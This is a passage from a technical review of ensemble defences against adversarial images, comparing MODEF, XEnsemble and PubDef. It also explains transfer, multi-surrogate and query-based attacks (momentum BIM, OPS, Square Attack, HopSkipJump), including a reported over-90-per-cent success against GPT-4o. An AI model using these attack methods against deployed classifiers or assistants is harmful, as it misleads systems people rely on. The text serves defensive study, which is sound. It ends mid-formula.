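Averaging takes account of each member's confidence, but one very confident member can outweigh several others. Devvrit, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models*, observed this with three adversarially trained classifiers for CIFAR-10. Summing the classifiers' raw class scores labelled 51.9 per cent of the attacked images correctly. Two of the members were right on about 66 per cent of these images, but the scores of the third, which was right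 on 49 per cent, pulled the sum towards the wrong class. A majority vote labelled 57.4 per cent correctly. Part of the difference may arise because a vote has no gradient for an attack to follow, which makes it harder to attack well. The gap was smaller among classifiers of nearly equal robustness, where the best result was 57.9 per cent for summed scores and 59.2 per cent for votes. MODEF limits the problem by averaging probabilities, so one verifier in a team of three can contribute at most a third of the total.

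*Robust Decision Aggregation with Adversarial Experts* (2024) found a similar pattern when some of the voters themselves were hostile. Averaging did well with a few hostile voters and much worse with many, while the majority vote's performance hardly changed.

Meng, Su and colleagues (2020) had better results with averaging in *ATHENA*. They trained 22 classifiers for CIFAR-100, each on images transformed in a different way. Against one version of JSMA, a randomly chosen classifier was wrong 52 per cent of the time, while the average of all 22 classifiers' raw scores was wrong 35 per cent of the time. The attacks targeted the undefended model and were not designed to push any of the 22 classifiers to an extreme score, which may explain why averaging did no harm.

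### Why two denoisers mostly reject

MODEF's denoising team uses a majority vote. Each denoiser cleans the image, and the target model labels each cleaned copy. If more than half of the copies get the same label, the system outputs one of those copies at random. Otherwise it rejects the image.

With only two denoisers, a majority requires both to agree, so the team can repair an image only if each denoiser would have repaired it alone. Its repair rate therefore cannot exceed that of the weaker denoiser. On MNIST the team repairs 28 per cent of the attacked images and flags 58 per cent, although the Gaussian denoiser alone repairs 73 per cent. On CIFAR-10 it repairs 37 per cent and flags another 37 per cent, while the salt-and-pepper denoiser alone repairs 66 per cent.

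The published rates also imply that one denoiser had usually succeeded when the team rejected an image. On MNIST the Gaussian denoiser repairs 73.4 per cent of the images, the salt-and-pepper denoiser 38.3 per cent, and both together 28.3 per cent. Exactly one of them therefore succeeds on $73.4 + 38.3 - 2 \times 28.3 = 55.1$ per cent, which is nearly all of the 58 per cent that the team rejects. On CIFAR-10 the same calculation gives 31 of the 37 per cent rejected. With one vote each way, the system had no basis for choosing the correct label.

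The team also does poorly on benign CIFAR-10 images. It labels 87.7 per cent correctly, rejects 6.6 per cent and mislabels 5.7 per cent. The undefended target model mislabels 5.2 per cent and rejects none.

### Two ways to join the layers

Chow and colleagues describe two designs for passing the denoisers' output to the verifiers. In the one-to-many design, the denoising team chooses a single cleaned image. The target model labels it, and the verifiers check the label and correct it if necessary. This design requires less computation than the other, but if the denoisers choose a badly cleaned image, the verifiers never receive any better one.

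In the many-to-many design, every verifier labels every cleaned copy. The system averages the verifiers' probabilities separately for each copy,

$$P_k(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} V_i\bigl(\mathcal{D}_k(x)\bigr),$$

where $\mathcal{D}_k(x)$ is the copy from denoiser $k$. It then finds the highest probability in any of these averages and returns the class it belongs to. The target model has no vote. Chow and colleagues also mention voting across the copies or pooling all the predictions.

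Chow and colleagues do not specify which design produced their main results. It cannot have been the one-to-many design with a majority vote of the two denoisers, because that would have rejected 58 per cent of the attacked digits before any verifier ran, and the full system rejected fewer than 1 per cent. It is also unclear how the many-to-many design rejects anything, since the most confident copy always supplies a label. They write only that the system can flag images it cannot repair.

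ATHENA avoids the choice between the two designs by giving each transformation its own classifier, trained on images transformed the same way. With 22 transformations, the system needs 22 classifier runs instead of one for every combination of transformation and verifier. But the defender has to train all of these classifiers, whereas MODEF can use models others have published.

### One handwritten 4 at each stage

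Chow and colleagues also ran the handwritten 4 that they had given to all ten verifiers through the full system. The verifiers here were the best kappa team, made up of the multilayer perceptron (MLP), MobileNet and the support vector machine (SVM). The table shows each label under six attacks, with its confidence in brackets where the paper gives it. The last column uses the many-to-many design.

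| Attack | Target model | MLP | MobileNet | SVM | Verifiers averaged | Denoisers and verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 9 (1.00) | 9 (0.88) | 4 (0.83) | 9 (0.52) | 9 (0.47) | 4 |
| BIM | 9 (1.00) | 9 (1.00) | 8 (0.99) | 9 (0.64) | 9 (0.55) | 4 (0.85) |
| CW∞ | 3 (1.00) | 9 (0.60) | 4 (0.99) | 4 (0.90) | 4 (0.63) | 4 (1.00) |
| CW₂ | 3 (1.00) | 4 (1.00) | 4 (1.00) | 4 (0.99) | 4 (1.00) | 4 |
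| CW₀ | 3 (1.00) | 4 (0.99) | 4 (0.99) | 4 (0.96) | 4 (0.98) | 4 (1.00) |
| JSMA | 3 (0.55) | 9 (0.91) | 4 (1.00) | 4 (0.37) | 4 (0.46) | 4 (0.96) |

The target model misclassifies the 4 every time. The denoising team recovers the correct label only after CW₂ and CW₀, the two attacks for which the target model classifies both cleaned copies correctly. The three verifiers, which use the uncleaned image, recover it after those two attacks and also after CW∞ and JSMA.

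After CW∞, MobileNet and the SVM assign label 4 probabilities of 0.9949 and 0.8961. If the MLP assigns it a probability near zero, the average is 1.891 / 3 = 0.63, which matches the published value. After JSMA, label 4 has the highest average, but it is only 0.46.

A threshold on the averaged confidence would not have separated the right answers from the wrong ones. A threshold of 0.5 would have rejected the wrong answer for FGSM but also the right one for JSMA, and it would have accepted the wrong answer for BIM, which had an averaged confidence of 0.55.

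The BIM image, which none of the ten verifiers recognised as a 4, is the best argument for using both layers. After denoising, the same three verifiers gave at least one cleaned copy an average probability of 0.85 of being a 4. But this is one image chosen as an illustration, and the full system still mislabels 14 per cent of the BIM digits.

### When the most confident copy is wrong

The many-to-many rule relies on the most confident average being the right one. Suppose that two cleaned copies of an image give these averages:

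| | Correct class | One wrong class |
|---|---|---|
| Copy A | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Copy B | 0.28 | 0.71 |
| Both copies pooled | 0.49 | 0.455 |

The highest single value is 0.71, so the rule returns the wrong label. Pooling returns the correct label because copy B still gives the correct class moderate support, while copy A gives the wrong class little.

Pooling can also fail. If copy A gave 0.75 to the correct class and 0.05 to the wrong one, and copy B gave 0.02 and 0.74, the most-confident rule would return the correct label. Pooling would return the wrong label, because the averages would be 0.385 for the correct class and 0.395 for the wrong one. The most-confident rule makes sense if one denoiser often fails completely, as the salt-and-pepper denoiser does against CW∞ on MNIST. Pooling is safer when both copies are usable and a small difference in confidence means little. Chow and colleagues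 do not compare the two rules.

### XEnsemble's test of agreement

XEnsemble decides whether to answer or reject by measuring how far apart the models' predictions are. The $L_1$ distance between two predictions $P$ and $Q$ adds up the differences in probability over all classes:

$$L_1(P,Q) = \sum_{j=1}^{K} |P_j - Q_j| .$$

The distance between two models' predictions is 0 when they are identical and 2 when each model is certain of a different class. If one model gives 0.9 to "4" and 0.1 to "9", and the other gives them 0.2 and 0.8, the distance is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4. Wei and Liu expect distances near 0 for benign images and between 1 and 2 for adversarial ones.

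XEnsemble ranks the verifiers' predictions by their distance from the target model's prediction and uses confidence to separate near ties. It returns the label if the distance is below a threshold and rejects the image otherwise.

Wei and Liu set the distance threshold at 0.5, but they explain it as a share of the models, saying that an image is rejected when more than half of them cannot agree. The ranking is also hard to take literally, because preferring the prediction closest to the target model's would preserve the attacker's label. If an attack has made the target model certain that a 4 is a 9, a verifier that makes the same mistake is at a distance near 0, while one that recognises the 4 is at a distance near 2. Because XEnsemble does repair most attacked images, the actual program probably also compares the verifiers with one another.

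Wei and colleagues found that lowering the threshold for rejection caught more attacked images but also rejected many more benign ones. They took three filters for ImageNet (a 3×3 median and two rotations) and rejected an image if the target model's prediction changed too much after filtering. With a threshold of 1.5, this flagged 84 per cent of the attacked images and 10 per cent of the benign images that the model would have labelled correctly. With a threshold of 0.5, it flagged 97 per cent of the attacked images and 59 per cent of those benign images. When they also used the three filters to return labels, the system repaired 73 per cent of the attacked images, flagged 11 per cent, and rejected only 3 per cent of the correctly classified benign ones.

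### What each layer adds

The table gives MODEF's average results as percentages. The benign columns count only correct labels.

| System | MNIST, repaired | MNIST, flagged | MNIST, benign | CIFAR-10, repaired | CIFAR-10, flagged | CIFAR-10, benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target model alone | 12 | 0 | 99.4 | 2 | 0 | 94.8 |
| Denoising team | 28 | 58 | 99.1 | 37 | 37 | 87.7 |
| Verifiers | 89 | 0 | 98.9 | 89 | 0 | 96.1 |
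| Both layers | 93 | 0.4 | 98.6 | 93 | 1.6 | 96.3 |

The verifiers account for most of the defence's success. Adding the denoisers raises the repair rate by about four points on each dataset, and most of that gain comes from a few attacks. On MNIST the repair rate rises from 71 to 87 per cent for FGSM and from 85 to 97 per cent for the CW∞ attack that targets the least likely class. On CIFAR-10 the two JSMA attacks account for about four-fifths of the gain, and the repair rate for one of them rises from 54 to 79 per cent. For FGSM and one CW₀ attack on CIFAR-10, adding denoisers lowers the repair rate by two points, or two of the 100 images per attack, but the system now flags 8 per cent of the images.

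On benign digits, the full system gives a wrong label 1.1 per cent of the time, nearly twice as often as the undefended model, and rejects another 0.35 per cent. On benign CIFAR-10 images, it is more accurate than the target model but less accurate than MODEF's best single verifier, ResNeXt, which reaches 97.3 per cent. Replacing the target model with ResNeXt would therefore have improved accuracy on these images more than the full system did.

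The ImageNet results suggest that how the layers are connected also matters. Rotating the picture by 6 degrees before the verification step lowered the best kappa team's average over twelve attacks from 95.1 to 94.1 per cent. A parallel arrangement, in which only the target model received the rotated copy and the verifiers received the original, reached 97 per cent. A bad rotation can affect only one vote in this arrangement, whereas Liu and colleagues suspect that in the sequential version errors from the rotation carry over into later steps.

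The evidence that rotating first does harm is weak. The sequential version lost 13 images on two FGSM attacks and had a net gain of one on the other ten. Wei and colleagues ran the comparison without the two targeted versions of FGSM. Their detailed results average 94.9 per cent for the verifiers alone and 94.7 per cent with rotation first, though their text still gives 95.1 and 94.1. The parallel version averages 97 per cent in both sets of results, so its advantage is better supported.

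In XEnsemble, much of the benefit from filters comes from extra rejections. On CIFAR-10, adding three filters to the best team raised the average defence success rate from 87 to 97 per cent. The share of attacked images repaired rose from 82 to 87 per cent, and the share rejected rose from 5 to 10 per cent. On ImageNet, the repaired share rose from 83 to 84 per cent and the rejected share from 11 to 13 per cent.

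### Rejections counted as correct answers

Wei and Liu report 90 per cent for XEnsemble on benign ImageNet pictures, compared with 69.5 per cent for the target model, and attribute the increase to ensemble learning. But the 90 per cent includes rejected pictures. XEnsemble labels 71.5 per cent correctly and rejects 17.5 per cent. (These add up to 89, so one of the published numbers is slightly off.) The share of pictures labelled correctly therefore rises by only two points.

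XEnsemble still reduces mistakes. The target model mislabels 30.5 per cent of benign pictures, and XEnsemble mislabels about 11 per cent. About 87 per cent of the labels XEnsemble gives are correct. This is valuable to a user who can do without an answer for one picture in six, but it is not the same as 90 per cent accuracy.

The benign accuracy figures for the verifiers alone also count rejections as successes. The Georgia Tech papers report 80.5 per cent for their best ImageNet team, made up of 67 per cent correct labels and 13.5 per cent rejections. The team labels fewer benign images correctly than the target model it protects. On CIFAR-10, Wei and Liu report 94.46 per cent for the full system. The breakdown contains a misprint, but it appears to mean 88.84 per cent correct and 5.62 per cent flagged. If so, the defence lowers the share of correct labels by six points from the target model's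 94.84 per cent, although the headline figure almost matches it. MODEF's benign accuracy counts only correct labels, so it isn't directly comparable with XEnsemble's.

### How many models run for each image

An undefended system runs one classifier per image. The table gives the number of steps for the teams in the experiments, calculated from the papers' descriptions.

| System | Denoising steps | Classifier runs |
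|---|---|---|
| MODEF on MNIST, one-to-many | 2 | 5 |
| MODEF on MNIST, many-to-many | 2 | 6 |
| MODEF on CIFAR-10, one-to-many | 2 | 12 |
| MODEF on CIFAR-10, many-to-many | 2 | 20 |
| Parallel rotation on ImageNet | 1 | 4 |
| XEnsemble on CIFAR-10 | 3 | 12 or 16 |

In the one-to-many design, the target model labels both cleaned copies for the denoisers' vote, and then each verifier runs once. On CIFAR-10, a third denoiser would add one classifier run in this design but ten in the many-to-many design, where every verifier runs on every copy. XEnsemble has two figures because Wei and Liu's text counts only the filtered copies, while their algorithm also sends the original image to every model. On ImageNet, the parallel arrangement scores higher than the sequential one and needs no more runs.

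With enough processors, the models can run in parallel, so the delay is roughly that of the slowest denoiser plus that of the slowest verifier, though the total computation stays the same. The filters can take longer than the classifiers, especially non-local means, which XEnsemble uses on CIFAR-10. Liu and colleagues point out that memory can be a constraint on phones. At their example of 25 megabytes per model, ten verifiers take up 250 megabytes. They recommend small teams because they found little connection between team size and accuracy.

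### What a rejection costs

Adversarial images are probably rare in most uses, so most rejected images will be benign. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 ImageNet images are adversarial. At its published rates, XEnsemble would reject about 1,750 benign images and one or two adversarial ones, so a person checking them would look at more than a thousand for every attack found. MODEF flags only 2 in 10,000 benign CIFAR-10 images, which would create almost no extra work, but it also flags fewer than 2 per cent of attacked images. It nearly always returns a label, and that label is wrong for about 6 per cent of attacked images.

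Whether to reject an image depends on what happens next. If a wrong label costs $c_w$, a rejection costs $c_r$, and the system's answer has a probability $p$ of being right, rejecting is cheaper when

$$(1-p)\,c_w > c_r .$$

If a wrong label is ten times as bad as a rejection, the system should reject any answer with less than a 90 per cent chance of being right. A rejection does little harm in an app that identifies plants, because the app can ask for another photo. A car approaching a junction needs another source of information, such as a map or a second sensor, if the system rejects an answer.

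The formula works only if the system's confidence reflects how often it is right, which attacks are designed to prevent. The target model was almost completely certain of its wrong answer for five of the six altered 4s. Averaging over verifiers gives lower confidence, but a 90 per cent limit would then have rejected the correct answers for CW∞ and JSMA with the verifiers alone, and for BIM with both layers.

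Some attackers may only need the system to reject the picture, not mislabel it, for example if they want to stop a car or block an automatic checkpoint.

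## Testing against attacks made on the unprotected model

MODEF's main result is a defence success rate of 94 per cent on both of its datasets. Chow and colleagues measured this against an oblivious attacker, computing every adversarial image on the unprotected target model.

### The MODEF test

For each dataset, they took the first 100 test images that the target model labelled correctly, ten from each class, and attacked them with seven algorithms. FGSM, BIM and DeepFool ran once each. JSMA and the three versions of CW ran twice, once targeting the most likely wrong class and once the least likely. This gave eleven attacks, or ten on MNIST, where they left out DeepFool. The settings came from an existing toolkit, EvadeML-Zoo.

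On CIFAR-10, nine of the eleven attacks misled the undefended model on all 100 images. On MNIST, the six CW attacks did the same, but FGSM misled the model on only 46 images, which makes MODEF's result for FGSM look better than it is. MODEF repaired or rejected 89 of the 100 FGSM digits. Its 11 failures are 24 per cent of the 46 images that had misled the undefended model, and Chow and colleagues report the same 24 per cent as the rate at which FGSM transfers to the full system. FGSM's low success rate has little effect on MODEF's result over all ten MNIST attacks.

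They compared MODEF with three older defences: adversarial training, defensive distillation (a single-network version of E-SMAD's approach) and an input-transformation ensemble, which classifies several altered copies of a picture and combines the answers. The table gives percentages over ten attacks, because the comparison leaves out DeepFool on CIFAR-10 as well. "Worst" is the result for the attack that did the most damage.

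| Defence | MNIST, benign | MNIST, average | MNIST, worst | CIFAR-10, benign | CIFAR-10, average | CIFAR-10, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MODEF | 98.6 | 94 | 86 | 96.3 | 94 | 80 |
| Adversarial training | 98.8 | 81 | 64 | 87.9 | 61 | 44 |
| Defensive distillation | 97.8 | 79 | 57 | 91.2 | 71 | 47 |
| Input-transformation ensemble | 98.2 | 43 | 21 | 80.1 | 44 | 19 |

MODEF wins 19 of the 20 comparisons. The exception is FGSM on digits, where adversarial training scores 91 per cent to MODEF's 89. MODEF repairs 93 per cent of the images on each dataset, so its lead doesn't come from counting rejections as successes.

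The rival defences were not strong, though. The MODEF paper gives no settings for them, but its CIFAR-10 figures match those of Wei and colleagues on all eight attacks that the two papers share, so the models were almost certainly the same. Wei and colleagues made the training images for their adversarially trained network with single-step FGSM, changing pixels by at most 0.0156. CW₀ and JSMA change a few pixels drastically, which none of those training images showed, and the network does worst against them (between 44 and 50 per cent on CIFAR-10). Chow and colleagues fairly criticise adversarial training for depending on the attack used in training, but a better-trained baseline would have been a harder test of that criticism.

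Wei and colleagues lacked the hardware for adversarial training or distillation on ImageNet, so they compared their system only with an input-transformation ensemble that averages over ten randomly cropped and padded copies of each image. That defence scored 77 per cent over the ten attacks with detailed results, while their system scored about 95 per cent.

### XEnsemble's stronger rivals

Wei and Liu compared XEnsemble with nine other defences on CIFAR-10, including a network trained on PGD images and four detectors that only reject inputs. Among the detectors, NIC checks whether activity inside the network follows patterns seen on benign images, and LID estimates how many dimensions the data have around the input. They also count MagNet as a detector, although it was built to repair images too.

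The published averages cover the eleven attacks and two sets of pictures that belong to none of CIFAR-10's classes. A defence that cannot reject inputs scores zero on those two sets by definition. The table therefore also gives the average over the attacks alone, as a percentage calculated from the detailed results.

| Defence | Can reject | Benign | Eleven attacks | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
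| Input-transformation ensemble | no | 80.1 | 44 | 38 |
| Adversarial training, FGSM | no | 87.9 | 61 | 52 |
| Ensemble adversarial training | no | 89.9 | 67 | 57 |
| Defensive distillation | no | 91.2 | 71 | 60 |
| Adversarial training, PGD | no | 86.8 | 72 | 61 |
| Feature squeezing | only rejects | 89.4 | 63 | 65 |
| LID | only rejects | 94.4 | 71 | 73 |
| MagNet | only rejects | 87.3 | 94 | 94 |
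| NIC | only rejects | 91.2 | 98.0 | 96.9 |
| XEnsemble | yes | 94.5 | 97.1 | 97.5 |

XEnsemble comes first in the published average only because the average includes the two extra sets. NIC is slightly ahead on the eleven attacks alone. It does better on seven of them, XEnsemble does better on three, and they tie on one. The detectors may also have been tested on different numbers of images. For example, Wei and Liu give feature squeezing a score of 0.133 against FGSM, which is not a possible score on 100 images.

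XEnsemble returns the correct label for 87 per cent of attacked images, while NIC never does. This is the better argument for XEnsemble, and it also holds against the defences that always return a label, the best of which, PGD training, labels 72 per cent correctly. PGD training also beats FGSM training by 11 points, so part of MODEF's lead over adversarial training comes from Chow and colleagues' choice of the FGSM version.

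### How much 100 images can show

A defence that succeeds on 94 of 100 images probably has a true success rate between 88 and 97 per cent (95 per cent Wilson interval). A two-point difference on a single attack, such as MODEF's deficit against adversarial training on FGSM digits, is therefore too small to show that either defence is better.

A thousand independent trials would narrow the interval to about 92 to 95 per cent, but averaging over ten attacks narrows it less because every attack uses the same 100 pictures. A badly written 4 that confuses the verifiers after one attack will often confuse them after another. If each picture gave the same result under every attack, ten attacks would provide no more information than one. The real interval lies between these extremes, and calculating it would require the results for each picture, which the papers don't give. The gap between MODEF and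 its three rivals is far too large to be chance, but the gap between XEnsemble and NIC could be.

The interval also accounts only for the choice of pictures, not for how the result would change with a different target model, different verifiers or different attacks.

### An ordinary network passes much of the test

XEnsemble's verifiers serve as a control because they are ordinary ResNets with no defence. On their own, they label between 64 and 68 per cent of the attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 61 per cent for the network trained on FGSM images. On MNIST, MODEF's plain support vector machine reaches 88 per cent, seven points more than adversarial training.

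The untreated ResNet-20 does well in this test because the attacker fitted the images to a different model, a DenseNet. This does not make it more robust than an adversarially trained network. The adversarially trained network lacks the same advantage because adversarial training, as Chow and colleagues describe it, retrains the target model itself and so presumably keeps the DenseNet architecture. Adversarial training is meant to withstand attacks computed on the defended network, which this test does not measure.

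The attacks were also easy for other networks to resist, since DeepFool, CW and JSMA all try to change the picture as little as possible. Wei and Liu ran CW with a margin of only 5. Their FGSM changed ImageNet pixels by at most two brightness steps out of 255, and their BIM by at most one. An attacker who expected other networks to check the prediction would push the image further past the decision boundary and choose a method designed to transfer between networks.

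### Attacks designed to transfer

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, compared more than a hundred such methods under the same conditions. They used 1,000 ImageNet-style pictures and let every attack change each pixel by up to 16 brightness steps. Most attacks used one surrogate model, a ResNet-50.

BIM, which appears in both the MODEF and XEnsemble tests, transferred worst of all the gradient-based attacks. Wang and colleagues explain that it overfits: it keeps following the gradient of one network into details that other networks do not share. A simple remedy is to add momentum. At each step the attack mixes the new gradient with a running total of the earlier ones,

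$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x \mathrm{Loss}(x'_t, l_x)}{\|\nabla_x \mathrm{Loss}(x'_t, l_x)\|_1}, \qquad x'_{t+1} = x'_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1}),$$

and then clips the result to the permitted range. Here $\mu$ sets how much of the earlier total survives and $\alpha$ is the step size. Directions that keep recurring add up, while those peculiar to one step fade.

Later attacks average the gradient over many altered versions of the picture, such as resized, shuffled or rotated ones. OPS, the strongest attack in the benchmark, combines such transformations with random perturbations. Others, such as MEF, search for images where the surrogate also misclassifies all nearby images, so that a small shift in the decision boundary does not undo the attack.

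The table gives the percentage of images that each model or defence mislabelled. The last two columns are for Liao and colleagues' denoiser (HGD) and DiffPure, both described earlier. ViT is a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. The last two attacks use ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception v3 as surrogates.

| Attack | Surrogates | VGG-16 | MobileNet-v2 | Inception v3 | ViT | HGD | DiffPure |
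|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 1 | 37 | 34 | 18 | 8 | 6 | 9 |
| BIM with momentum | 1 | 58 | 53 | 37 | 15 | 18 | 13 |
| MEF | 1 | 95 | 94 | 91 | 68 | 87 | 44 |
| OPS | 1 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 91 | 98 | 89 |
| Averaged prediction | 4 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 32 | 63 | 21 |
| MBA | 4 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 54 | 91 | 25 |

These percentages don't carry over directly to XEnsemble's ImageNet test, because the limit of sixteen brightness steps is eight times the change FGSM could make there. But every row has the same limit, and the success rate against Inception v3 rises from 18 per cent with BIM to 99 per cent with OPS. A defence that withstands BIM has therefore passed one of the easiest transfer tests.

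OPS images crafted using only ResNet-50 mislead VGG-16 and Inception v3 nearly every time. All three models are among XEnsemble's four ImageNet verifiers. The attack's success against the two denoisers is just as worrying for a cross-layer defence. An attack that still works after dozens of random transformations may well survive a median filter or a rotation by a few degrees, although the benchmark did not include those filters.

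An adversarially trained network held up better, though OPS still misled it on 61 per cent of the images. The weakest attacks misled it on about 40 per cent, which suggests that it mislabels roughly that many images without any attack. It would therefore often be wrong as a verifier, despite its greater resistance to attack.

### Do the misled models agree?

These attacks succeed if they produce any wrong label, so the fooled verifiers might still output different labels and cause a rejection. Targeted attacks would remove that protection. They used to transfer poorly, and many still do. One method in the benchmark, SU, always succeeds on ResNet-50 but makes VGG-16 output the target label only 6 per cent of the time.

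L2T, which searches for the best combination of transformations at each step, does far better. After 300 steps on ResNet-50, its images received the attacker's label from that network every time, from MobileNet-v2 89 per cent of the time, from VGG-16 81 per cent and from Inception v3 79 per cent. These rates imply that at least three of the four networks gave the attacker's label on at least 74 per cent of the images. On those images, a majority vote would have returned that label, and the networks would not have disagreed enough to cause a rejection.

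Denoising would have helped here, since the same L2T images produced the attacker's label after DiffPure only 3 per cent of the time. The targeted version of OPS got past DiffPure on 39 per cent of the images but made VGG-16 output the attacker's label on only 20 per cent. None of the targeted attacks listed did well against both ordinary networks and diffusion purification, which is the best evidence in the benchmark for combining a strong denoiser with several verifiers.

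### Attacking several models at once

Yanpei Liu, Xinyun Chen and colleagues introduced the multi-surrogate attack in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2017), two years before MODEF. In its untargeted form, the attacker looks for an image within the limit that maximises

$$\mathrm{Loss}\Bigl(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} F_i(x'),\; l_x\Bigr),$$

where $F_i(x')$ is the list of class probabilities from surrogate $i$. This is the "averaged prediction" row in the table above. The quantity in brackets is also what MODEF's verifiers compute when they average their probabilities. An attacker who happened to use the same models would be attacking the vote itself, perhaps without knowing that a vote takes place.

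The attack fools each of the four surrogates on 99.4 to 100 per cent of the images, so all four must have been wrong together on at least 98.8 per cent. It works less well on networks that differ from the surrogates, and ViT mislabels only 32 per cent. But the same attack misled ViT on only 15 per cent when ResNet-50 was the sole surrogate, so adding three surrogates, none of them a transformer, doubled the success rate. Against HGD, the rate rose from 18 to 63 per cent.

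Attackers can use many more than four models. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, report that success keeps rising as surrogates are added, including against defended models, and reached more than 90 per cent against GPT-4o, a commercial model with secret weights. Computing time need not rise in proportion to the number of surrogates. In *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025), an attack that drew on four surrogates but used only two at each step misled eight test models 44.4 per cent of the time on average. Using all four at every step raised this to 45.2 per cent but took nearly twice as long.

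Brau and colleagues (2025), however, argue in *TransferBench* that earlier tests of multi-surrogate attacks favoured the attacker, because they did not examine how the choice of surrogates affects transfer or how well the attacks work against robust models. The benchmark's 16 scenarios include surrogates of similar or different architecture and both ordinary and robust target models. Existing attacks did not generalise to the harder scenarios. A defender whose models are robust and unlike the attacker's is thus safer than the highest published success rates suggest. MODEF has neither advantage, because its verifiers are ordinary networks that Chow and colleagues downloaded.

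### Training against public models

Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *PubDef*, designed a defence against this kind of attacker. In their version, the attacker can download every public model for the task and attack any of them, but cannot train a model or send the protected system long series of queries. They collected 24 public models for each dataset, half of them trained to be robust, and combined each with 11 attack algorithms. They score a defence by its accuracy under the most damaging of the 264 combinations, which is much stricter than taking an average.

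PubDef trains a single network on images made in advance by attacking a few public models. In general form, it minimises

$$\mathrm{Loss}(f(x), y) + \sum_i \pi_i\, \mathrm{Loss}(f(x'_i), y),$$

where $x'_i$ is the picture after attack $i$ and $\pi_i$ the weight given to that attack. In practice it mostly suffices to draw one attack at random at each step. For CIFAR-10 the attacks come from just four public models: an ordinary one, two trained on adversarial images (one limited by $L_\infty$, the other by $L_2$), and one trained to cope with corruptions. These are the results in per cent.

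| Defence | CIFAR-10, benign | CIFAR-10, worst attack | ImageNet, benign | ImageNet, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3 | 0.0 | 80.4 | 0.0 |
| Best adversarially trained network | 85.3 | 68.8 | 63.0 | 36.2 |
| DVERGE with adversarial training | 87.6 | 59.6 | – | – |
| TRS with adversarial training | 86.9 | 66.7 | – | – |
| PubDef | 96.1 | 88.6 | 78.6 | 63.0 |

DVERGE and TRS are ensembles whose training discourages shared weaknesses, yet on CIFAR-10 neither beats a single adversarially trained network. PubDef beats all three and loses almost no benign accuracy. It was trained only on PGD images from four models, and the other 260 attacks lowered its CIFAR-10 accuracy by 1.7 points. On ImageNet, attacks not used in training lowered its accuracy by 7.6 points. Sitawarin and colleagues suspect that transfer attacks resemble one another more than researchers had assumed.

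The choice of public models matters more than their number. Leaving out the $L_2$-trained model lowered the result by 28.5 points and leaving out the corruption-trained one lowered it by 31.7, while using all 24 added only about one point.

They also attacked four public models at once, running all 11 algorithms on each of three different groups of four. The strongest of these 33 attacks left PubDef with 91.7 per cent accuracy, so it did less damage than the strongest attack on a single model. They did not try the newer multi-surrogate methods, and their tests predate attacks such as OPS.

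One of their preliminary experiments is directly relevant to MODEF's idea of drawing a random team for each image. They trained four networks, each against attacks from a different public model, and calculated the best way to choose among them at random. When attacker and defender both played optimally, the defender was right 73 per cent of the time. A single network trained against all four sources was right at least 90 per cent of the time against each. They chose one network rather than taking a vote, but the result suggests that each member's robustness matters more than keeping the choice secret.

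### Teams that anyone can download

Public models make a team easy to build, but they also let an attacker obtain the same members. Random selection then offers little protection, because the attacker can target the whole pool without knowing which models the defender chose. An attack on a handful of public ResNets would probably transfer to many of MODEF's closely related CIFAR-10 verifiers, though Chow and colleagues did not test this.

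Training the verifiers privately helps only partly, because transfer attacks are designed to mislead other networks of familiar types. Private verifiers trained the way PubDef was would be more promising. They could replace ordinary verifiers with almost no loss of benign accuracy, although none of these studies tested them in a voting team. They would have to remain private, since an attack computed on PubDef itself reduces its accuracy to zero.

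Releasing robust verifiers may also help attackers fool other people's systems. *Defense That Attacks* reports that perturbations computed on adversarially trained models transfer better than those computed on standard ones.

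## Testing against attackers who query the protected system

Neither the MODEF paper nor the XEnsemble paper reports an attack that queried the protected system. Wei and Liu mention that an attacker could probe a private model through its prediction interface to build a surrogate, but do not test this. The evidence on query attacks therefore comes from other defences, some of them ensembles and others single networks that disguise their outputs.

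### How the attacks use the answers

A score-based attack watches the gap between the two highest probabilities that the system returns,

$$f(x) = P_{\text{top}}(x) - P_{\text{second}}(x).$$

The label changes when the gap reaches zero, so the attacker looks for small changes to the image that shrink it. One method estimates the gradient from pairs of answers:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{f(x+\mu u_i) - f(x)}{\mu}\, u_i .$$

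Each $u_i$ is a random pattern of pixel changes, and $\mu$ is a small step size. The sum gives a positive weight to patterns that widen the gap and a negative weight to those that narrow it, so $\hat{g}$ points roughly towards a wider gap. The attacker steps in the opposite direction and repeats the process.

Square Attack does not use a gradient. It changes a randomly placed square of pixels, keeps the change if the gap shrinks and discards it otherwise. In *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) ran it on an undefended CIFAR-10 network, changing each pixel by at most 0.05, or about 13 brightness steps. It succeeded on 99 per cent of the images within 1,000 queries, and the successful attacks took 112 queries on average.

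If the system returns only a label, the attacker cannot see the gap. The Boundary attack and HopSkipJump start from an image that already has a wrong label and move it towards the benign image. HopSkipJump first searches the line between the two images for the point where the label flips. Each query halves the remaining interval, so ten queries locate the point to within a thousandth of the distance between the images. It then submits random variations of the image at that point. Some get the wrong label and some the correct one, and comparing the two groups shows roughly which direction leads into the wrong class. The attack steps in that direction, searches back towards the benign image and usually ends up a little closer to it.

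An attacker can also use the answers as training data. In a method by Papernot and colleagues, the attacker submits a set of images, trains a surrogate $S$ on the labels that come back, and then adds a shifted copy of every image:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \lambda\,\mathrm{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x S_{O(x)}(x)\bigr),$$

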